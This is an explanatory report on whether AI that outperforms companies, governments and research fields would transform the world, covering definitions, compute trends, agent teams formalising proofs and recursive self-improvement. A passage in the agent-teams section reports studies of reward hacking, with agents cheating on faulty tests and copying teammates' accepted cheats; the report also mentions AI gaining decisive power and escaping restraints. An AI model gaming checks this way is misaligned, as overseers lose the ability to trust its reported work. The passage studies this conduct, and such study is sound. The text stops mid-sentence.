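# Would AI That Outperforms Human Institutions Be Transformative?

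## What it means for AI to outperform human institutions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the development of computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a contract, writing software or proving a theorem. Researchers have mostly compared these systems with individuals, for example by having a chess program play a grandmaster or a medical program take a student's exam. But people do most large projects in organisations, because no one could build an airliner or run a health service alone. Many researchers and company leaders now ask what would happen if AI outperformed organisations too, and some expect a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

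In its plainest form the claim is that AI which does better than companies, governments and research fields would transform the world. It has three steps:

1. AI systems come to outperform the best that large, well-organised groups of human experts could do on nearly all tasks.
2. Their work makes science and engineering advance much faster.
3. Faster research changes the economy on the scale of industrialisation, or gives decisive power to whoever controls the systems (possibly to the systems themselves).

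Each step can happen without the next. An AI that designs better drugs than any company may still have to wait for clinical trials, and the country with the best laboratories can lose a war. In this report, "the threshold" is the point at which AI outperforms expert groups, and "weaker AI" is any AI below it, including systems as good as individual experts.

### Models, agents and effective compute

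Present-day AI systems are built around a model, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training on text, images and other data until the outputs become useful. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a model plus whatever lets it act, such as standing instructions, tools like a web browser, and sometimes a way to call other AI systems. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system rather than the model alone. They concede that, awkwardly, the same model then scores higher with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But testing the whole system seems hard to avoid when comparing AI with institutions, since a company is also people plus equipment.

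Compute means computing power. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate its growth from three trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as owning three times as many chips. Multiplied together:

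1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year, which would compound to 10 billion-fold over ten years. All three numbers are uncertain, and by some measurements the gain from algorithms alone is sixfold. Genewein and colleagues also expect the computing cost of a fixed AI job to drop at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

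Growth in effective compute does not translate directly into ability. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth yields one step a year. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow at that steady pace, exponentially, or somewhere in between.

### Whom the AI has to beat

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as a person, but authors disagree about which person. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could be used wherever a job would otherwise need human intelligence. They propose comparing a system with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the share it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as their standard. Keep the Future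 Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a far higher bar. It defines "full" AGI as performing at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, which no individual does and only a large collection of experts could. What one author calls AGI is therefore close to what another calls superintelligence. From here on, AGI has its more common meaning of a system roughly as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks.

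Matching a person is a long way from matching a firm. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show why with a toy economy in which every worker has one score for coding and one for writing. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that one weak skill drags down. A coder who scores 9 and 1 has a competence of

2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

and a writer who scores 1 and 9 has the same. Put both in one firm and their average skills are 5 and 5, so the firm's competence is 5. Now take an AI that scores 3 on each skill. With a competence of 3 it beats the coder and the writer separately and loses to the pair. A second copy of the AI would not raise that figure, because it has the same skills as the first. Imas and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and real firms lose effort to meetings and crossed purposes. But AGI could plainly become common while institutions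 still did better work.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the usual name for a system at or past the threshold, though older definitions set a lower bar. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and a single brain does many things better, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added a category for groups, called collective superintelligence. The forum entry *Collective superintelligence* defines this as a system of many smaller intellects that far outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Those existing systems include today's organisations. The smaller intellects could be people, so a much better organised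 humanity might qualify without AI.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he defines a *t*-AGI as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t*. The time limit doesn't apply to the AI. A one-minute AGI would beat most experts at answering questions about a short passage, a one-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers or negotiating business deals, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup. Ngo extends the scale to groups by defining a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as a system that beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*. He describes superintelligence as roughly a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, meaning it beats everyone alive working together for a year. Ngo stops at a year because longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, almost always split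 into parts that people can do without understanding the whole project. A commenter on the post objected that learning a profession from scratch takes longer than a year and does not obviously split.

Genewein and colleagues ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. Such a group is the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also take much less time, perhaps a tenth as long or less. The comparison is with the best the group could achieve under any arrangement, including handing the job to its most talented member, which answers Bostrom's point about conversation.

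One real task shows how far apart these bars are. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI ported Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. If a skilled engineer can translate and check 200 lines a day, the port would take one person 2,500 working days, or about eleven years, and a team of eleven about one year.

| Definition | Whom the AI has to beat | Does the port clear the bar? |
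|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Yes; the median person cannot program |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom (1998) | The best individual | Yes, at least on speed |
| (1 year, 1 person), Ngo | One expert with a year | Yes; the expert would not finish |
| (1 year, 8 billion people), Ngo | Everyone, for a year | No; a small team would finish, and speed earns nothing |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years | On speed perhaps, on quality probably not |

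(All five also require success on most or nearly all other tasks, so no single port could settle the matter.)

Completing the port doesn't show that a system has passed the threshold, because a big team can do it comfortably. The evidence has to come from problems that big teams can't solve. AI has begun to solve problems that specialists had long failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. But nobody ever put tens of thousands of mathematicians on that conjecture for ten years, so we can only guess what they would have achieved.

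### Why the comparison moves

Institutions also use AI, so outperforming the best of them becomes harder as models improve. A law firm with good AI agents, for example, can do more than it could without them. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people may use any technology they can invent. People could then match ASI at any task by building ASI and giving it the task, so no system could ever count as superior to humans.

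That is why they fix the technology at 2010 and the time at ten years, which they judge too short to build ASI first. Bostrom had faced the same difficulty and defined collective superintelligence relative to the early twenty-first century, noting that present-day humanity might look nearly superintelligent by Pleistocene standards. The fixed date makes some comparisons awkward. Rust had no stable release until 2015 and Zig is newer, so experts in 2010 could not attempt the Bun port as stated and would need an equivalent task.

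A larger drawback of comparing AI with institutions from a fixed date is that it measures power poorly. The comparison is useful for economic growth, because growth depends on how much more work gets done than before, whoever does it. But power depends on an advantage over current rivals. A government whose AI outperforms every research field of 2010 gains little advantage over a neighbour whose AI is nearly as good. So a system could cross the threshold and speed up research everywhere without giving anyone power over their rivals.

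Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which ASI arrives when the system alone does virtually as well as the system working with a large group of humans. This bar could be much higher, since people with AI may continue to outperform AI alone for a long time. They decide against this definition, partly because even a very powerful system would still need people to direct it towards results people find worthwhile.

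### What counts as transformative

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This became the term's usual meaning. Readers kept taking it for something milder, so Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, later charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

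Karnofsky's short definition leaves much to judgment, so he added a longer one that AI can meet in any of three ways. First, AI could be able to do all the work human scientists would do to develop another technology, which then drives a transition of that size. Second, it could be able to do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Third, a technology that consists mainly of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a transition. None of these requires AGI, let alone ASI, and weaker AI with a few very strong abilities might be enough.

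In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found the word "transformative" too loose and proposed dividing it into levels. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources.

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war.
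- Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

From here on, "transformative" refers to the radical level, which matches Karnofsky's sense of the word. Someone who calls AI transformative because it resembles electricity is making a much smaller claim.

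Some work on economic growth uses a number instead, namely world output growing by 30% a year. At that rate output doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. At 3%, which is near the recent pace, a doubling takes about 23 years.

### Which version can be tested

Some of these definitions assume the answer. If transformative AI means AI that causes an industrial-scale transition, then "transformative AI would transform the world" is true by definition and gives no information about any system a company might build. Definitions of ASI can make the same assumption less visibly. Genewein and colleagues require superiority in virtually all domains of human activity. Making a country rich and winning a war are both human activities, but anyone who counts those outcomes among the tasks has already assumed that ASI would be transformative.

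The preprint *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has an example of each kind of definition. It sets a measurable threshold for every family of tasks. The average quality of the AI's work must exceed that of expert groups under identical constraints by at least a set number of standard errors, such as 2, so that luck is an unlikely explanation. But the same definition also requires the system to keep improving itself at an increasing rate, which takes much of the research step for granted.

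Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have the opposite problem. They define their levels by the *potential* for change, which is sensible because nobody can be certain of effects in advance. But a century without any transformation would not refute a claim about potential.

Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages is better suited to a test because it describes what AI can do and at what price, without assuming the effects. Karnofsky says that neither of the two definitions strictly implies the other. The threshold of outperforming human institutions can be separated from its effects in the same way. A testable version of the claim would be that once AI beats large expert groups on a broad set of tasks chosen in advance, at no greater cost, world output will grow by at least 30% in some year within a stated period. The tasks should be ones that judges can score without waiting for economic effects,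 such as proofs, designs, programs and plans. The claim would be false if AI met the threshold and growth stayed near 3% throughout the period.

Nobody will hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years to serve as a control group. A partial substitute is the work a large research field produced between 2010 and 2020, when thousands of people started from about the same point as the AI. Developers would have to keep everything published after that point out of the AI's training data, or the AI would already have been trained on the results.

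The other problem is that Karnofsky set no deadline, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with a version in which the transition takes much less time than the earlier revolutions did. Muehlhauser suggests that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed, though most were still to come. A test ending in 1810 would have missed those later effects, but without an end date, no result could count against the claim. Growth figures also do not measure power, so they could miss a small group using AI to seize a state in a year when output fell.

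## How AI could outperform organised groups of people

To pass the threshold, AI has to outperform well-organised groups of people. How hard that is depends on the task, because organisation helps a lot with some kinds of work and hardly at all with others.

### What organisation adds and what it costs

People in a group can work on different parts of a job at the same time, and each can take the part that suits them. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of aircraft in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. The person working on the wing needs to know what the engines weigh, but not how to build them.

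Other jobs don't divide like this. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best players. The company could have its strongest player play, but thousands of colleagues would add little, and the world champion would still win. Something similar happened in chess in 1999, when Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat "the World" in a single game. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how four world-class players suggested moves for the World, and tens of thousands of people analysed the options and voted. One game is weak evidence, and a majority vote may be a poor way to choose chess moves. But if the World had let its best player decide every move, it would have played at the level of one person.

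Two small calculations show why extra people can add so little. Suppose a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among *n* people. Compared with one person working alone, the group is faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*n*)

Ten people are 5.3 times as fast as one and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast, but no group, however large, is ten times as fast.

When a group needs one good plan, everyone can propose one and the group can pick the best. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of 10,000 will be 3.9 better. Having a thousand times as many people therefore multiplies the advantage by only about 2.5. Even this overestimates the gain, because it assumes that people think independently and that the group can recognise the best plan. Managers, for example,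 may turn down an idea because they would never have thought of it.

Organisation also has drawbacks. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. Companies limit this communication with departments and managers, but each layer of management adds delay and loses information. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies often plan less well than their cleverest employee. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, can combine many people's knowledge of what will happen, but nobody knows a comparable way to combine their judgment about what to do. Very few companies run prediction markets, perhaps because the forecasts tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

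So how hard it is for AI to outperform an organisation depends on the task. On a task like chess, an AI that beats the best individual has more or less beaten the best organisation too. IBM's computer Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov two years before he beat the World team. On a task like designing an airliner, AI has to match the combined work of many specialists, and being better than any single engineer is nowhere near enough.

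### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* covers a talk in which Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In his view, corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are all superintelligent because they can do things that individuals can't. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Factories gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers used it to improve their own steps. Weyl sees AI as another way of extending relationships like these. He thinks building it as something separate from people makes it less useful, and makes it dangerous because it loses the feedback that keeps a system stable.

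AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, accepts only part of this. Companies can do far more than one person when a job can be split into pieces small enough for one person, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But no company could write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hired, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

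A commenter on the article was less sure, and saw no reason why a clever enough organisation of ordinary minds could not behave like one greater mind. The commenter may be right about depth of thought. Nobody can rerun the history of physics with a group in Einstein's place, and Einstein himself had help with the mathematics. The argument is weaker for speed, because a question takes longer to answer when it passes through five people than when one person handles it.

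Much of this disagreement is about the word "superintelligent". Even if companies count as superintelligent, the threshold is still the point at which AI outperforms them, and the claim that this would transform the world is no stronger or weaker. Weyl's practical point matters more. If AI works well only when people keep correcting it, the best organisations will keep combining people and AI, and AI alone might never outperform them.

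People also use the comparison to argue that society might survive artificial superintelligence, since it mostly survives companies, which are powerful and whose goals don't always match the public's. Yudkowsky replies that companies operate under restraints that an AI system might escape. Their rivals, their trading partners and the governments above them all consist of people who think as fast as the companies' own staff. There are also limits to what those staff will do. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prison, and even a tobacco company's employees would presumably refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them too.

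Yudkowsky contrasts companies with an AI that runs as many perfectly cooperative copies, thinks much faster than people and can rewrite its own basic workings, which no company can do with its employees' brains. But perfect cooperation between copies is an assumption about future systems, and AI teams have had mixed results so far.

### Copying, speed, memory and shared experience

Genewein and colleagues list the properties that digital systems have and people lack. All of them become more valuable as computing power grows.

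The most important advantage may be that AI systems can be copied. A developer can copy a system along with everything it has learned, run as many copies as the computers allow, and pause them when the work runs out, whereas a company that wants a second brilliant engineer may need decades to train one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Copying could give a laboratory a whole staff as good as the best person in the field, which no laboratory has ever had. Copies of a generalist bring no new skills, as in the toy economy of Imas and colleagues, but a developer can train one copy into a specialist and then copy the specialist.

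The drawback is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. In the plan-picking example, the best of 1,000 independent plans is about 3.2 standard deviations better than average. If the planners are near-identical and nine-tenths of the variance in their plans is common to all of them, the advantage shrinks to

3.2 × √0.1 ≈ 1.0

which is about what four independent people would manage.

An organisation can't think faster than its members. Developers can use extra computing power to speed up a single line of reasoning or to run many lines at once, though with diminishing returns, and current models can read several books in seconds. This helps with exactly the work that hiring can't speed up. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, a thousand extra people leave that tenth untouched, while a system that thinks ten times as fast gets through it in a tenth of the time. (The gain applies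 only to thinking. Concrete still takes as long to set.)

AI can also have a much larger working memory than a person, so it can use more information at once. An organisation's knowledge is spread across many people, who spend much of their working time sharing it. Genewein and colleagues, citing N. Lawrence, mention a possible downside. People can communicate so little at a time that they have to form compact, abstract ideas about the world, and a machine that can hold every detail may never learn to do this. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of those abstractions, but it's unclear whether that is enough.

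The last advantage is shared experience. Engineers summarise what they learn for colleagues in meetings or documents, whereas copies of the same model can exchange complete records of what they saw and did. Developers can also average the training adjustments from many copies, so that each learns from all the others. Genewein and colleagues add that watching isn't always enough to learn how to act, because a record of someone else's decisions may not show which of them caused the result. Shared records can also spread bad habits as easily as good ones.

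### How soon AI labour could match human labour

Because developers can copy AI workers, people have tried to forecast when there will be enough of them to match humanity. Suppose that all AI systems together do 0.1% as much cognitive work as people do, that this amount grows *g*-fold each year, and that human work stays constant. AI work then equals human work after

*t* = ln(1/0.001) / ln *g*

years. With tenfold growth that is three years, and with fourfold growth it is about five. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

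| AI work today, as a share of human work | Years to parity at 4× a year | At 10× a year | At 25× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 0.01% | 6.6 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 0.001% | 8.3 | 5 | 3.6 |

The date of parity depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. Nobody knows how much cognitive work AI does today, but an estimate that is ten times too high makes the predicted date only one year too early at tenfold annual growth, or 1.7 years too early at fourfold. If AI work grew by half each year instead, parity would be 17 years away from a start of 0.1%. Growth also wouldn't stop at parity. At tenfold growth, AI would be doing ten times as much work as all of humanity one year later.

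The rates in the table come from published estimates. Fourfold is roughly how fast Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI job to fall, so it is the growth in AI workers that a constant budget could buy. Tenfold is their figure for effective compute. The highest rate comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who work at the research organisation Forethought. They estimate that the efficiency of running a model of given ability improves about tenfold a year and that the computing power available for running models grows 2.5 times a year:

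10 × 2.5 = 25

Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. Growing 25-fold means an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times as fast.

The efficiency figure is the weak part of this argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with prices. Running a model at about the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. But prices also fall when companies compete, as Genewein and colleagues note. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that efficiency improves in line with effective training compute, which grows about tenfold a year. One of their footnotes gives a weaker relation, in which doubling efficiency takes four times the training compute. A tenfold increase in training compute would then make models only √10, or about 3.2, times as efficient to run, and AI work would grow about eightfold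 a year instead of 25-fold. If AI work starts at 0.1% of human work, it would reach parity in 3.3 years instead of 2.1. The conclusion that AI labour could overtake human labour within a few years still holds at this slower rate, as long as the trends continue.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the argument to research, which employs roughly ten million people. They define parity as the point at which AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would, and think it likely within two decades and possibly much sooner. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after parity, even if training runs stop growing. At that rate, a population of 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts would grow to the equivalent of ten million in 2.9 years and eight billion in seven.

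This reasoning has a gap, though, because parity is defined by results but calculated by counting copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers, and acknowledge that people could reasonably disagree. I think the count leaves out three things, which don't all change the result in the same direction.

 

Counting AI workers could overstate what they can achieve, because the count leaves out quality. Ten thousand competent AI physicists may not solve a problem that needs an Einstein. But the count could also be too low, because developers can use new computing power for smarter systems instead of more copies, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smarter systems to be worth more.

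Coordination is another. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. On the estimate MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a hundred times as much research effort in a year speeds progress up by only

100^0.75 ≈ 32

times. They also cite work suggesting that about half of this apparent loss arises because a growing field recruits less able people. Copies of one model wouldn't get worse as their number grew, so AI teams might lose less than human teams do.

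People also rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how they use without writing it down. The line workers in Weyl's Kaizen example knew things about their machines that no manual contained. A model that learned mainly from text lacks this knowledge, and so do a million copies of it. AI could therefore do more total work than humanity and still lack knowledge that most factories need.

### Evidence from teams of AI agents

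Two mathematical projects in 2026 show how well AI agents can divide a very large job. Each translated an existing human proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in, but a Lean proof must include them, so the translation can take years.

The first project was Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, set dozens of Claude agents to work on a Lean version, and they finished in 11 days. Their proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and is 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement,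 but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

The agents succeeded because their work was better organised than in earlier attempts, when they soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic had moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which, so any agent can see what is ready to prove next. Agents also checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. They were bad at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

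In November Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents running a newer model, without Prove2Me or guidance from a researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that the team took 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999, and they used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. The run was about nine times as fast as the original, but the extra agents don't account for all of the speedup, because the team also had a better model, a list of 60 statements outlining the proof, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

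The second, larger project formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof across some 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 notable problems that the work exposed in the published record. This was a mixed organisation of the kind Weyl favours, since *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) names 31 human contributors, and the agents started from a blueprint.

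For comparison, 15 people had needed six years to formalise a single part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026), a Chinese news article about a team led from Tsinghua University. The team's AI system had formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months. When the article appeared in early September, a team member said the full classification was still a huge distance away, but Axiom announced it less than eight weeks later.

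The Tsinghua project also gives a rare measurement of what dividing the work achieved. The proof of its final theorem contains 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each depends on the one before has 458 layers. If every statement took equally long, perfect division could make the work about

30,298 / 458 ≈ 66

times as fast as proving one statement at a time. Running independent tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times as fast. Poor coordination may explain the shortfall, or the team may simply have run few agents at once.

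These projects worked far faster than human groups have. But formalisation suits AI teams unusually well, because the human proof already shows where to divide the job and Lean rejects any piece that is wrong, so no agent has to trust another. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. He was still impressed by what it shows about formalisation.

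Teams of AI agents have more trouble without a clear structure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and a defined answer, but struggle when they have to work together as long-term colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

AI agents can also teach each other to cheat. Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents worked on programming exercises that included a faulty test. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) adds that the instructions forbade them to get around the test but allowed them to report it.

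When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, even with no teammates' work to look at. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid changed only the label to mark the cheat as rejected, most agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

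This is the downside of shared experience, and it could make a large AI organisation less reliable than its individual members. But it doesn't seem inevitable. Newsroom America reports that one of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, the software developer Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code. Since Mawer tested only one product, the choice of model could explain the result just as well.

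Most research has no checker like Lean, and good test scores can hide how much that matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which the best systems of early 2025 matched experts up to a time limit of about four hours. But these problems are self-contained and well defined, and give quick feedback.

Researchers in a real laboratory also have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. A large team of agents could produce a thousand proposals for what to try next, but these would help little if the agents choosing among them couldn't tell which is best.

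## AI research that speeds up AI research

AI research suits AI agents better than most science does, because an agent can test many of its ideas by running a program and reading the score. Discoveries in AI research, unlike those in chemistry or history, can also improve the agents that make them. If AI systems as good as expert researchers built better AI, that AI could do the same, and repeating the process might produce AI that outperforms human institutions.

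The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In this report, an intelligence explosion means a period in which AI improves AI research and each improvement makes the next come faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's line and argues that he was too sure, because progress could slow down even if AI did all the research. Each discovery could be harder to make than the last, or another input such as computing power could run short.

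### What AI already does in AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment mostly means writing code and collecting data, and AI agents have become much better at writing code. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

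Research output may grow by less than code output. Thomas Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, he argues that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code still implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, for instance, one common formula gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much.

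Progress in choosing ideas is harder to measure. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Models have also become much better at reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

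### A model of the loop

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and research speeds up in proportion to software efficiency.

Each doubling of efficiency then has two opposite effects. The same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore

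2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1.2 this comes to 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last and progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.7 it comes to 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35% more time and progress slows. At *r* = 1, the pace stays the same. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take if the first doubling takes six months.

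| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% longer | 512 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

So a fairly small difference in *r* determines whether a gain takes a few years or a generation. But at *r* = 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within 4.6 years, which is impossible, so something must slow progress before then.

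It also assumes that every improvement helps at once, but a developer has to train, test and install a new AI model before it can do any research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in a similar model, along with the growing difficulty of progress. With a longer delay, even a strong loop takes more time to show its effects.

### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can measure *r* directly, but it can be estimated. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is roughly the first growth rate divided by the second. In their paper, Cunningham and colleagues use this method, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham had introduced in METR's *Notes* in July 2026.

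For efficiency they take a threefold gain a year from better algorithms, as Genewein and colleagues do. For effort they combine two inputs. Staff at frontier companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Taking both as roughly threefold gives

*r* ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

which is exactly the boundary between slowing down and speeding up.

Other published growth rates for efficiency give very different values of *r*. For the main stage of training, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. With effort still growing threefold, these give an *r* of about 0.4 and 0.8. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process, which gives 2.1. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether *r* is above or below 1, and all of it comes from a period when people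 did most of the research.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the same question for Forethought in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite that study as evidence that past progress in AI algorithms would not have accelerated by itself. An explosion in progress would need AI to help speed up the research.

That push is still only partial, so *r* = 1 isn't yet the right test. Cunningham and colleagues work out what the test would be today. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. With *r* at 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least

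1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%

They then estimate what a point has been worth. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

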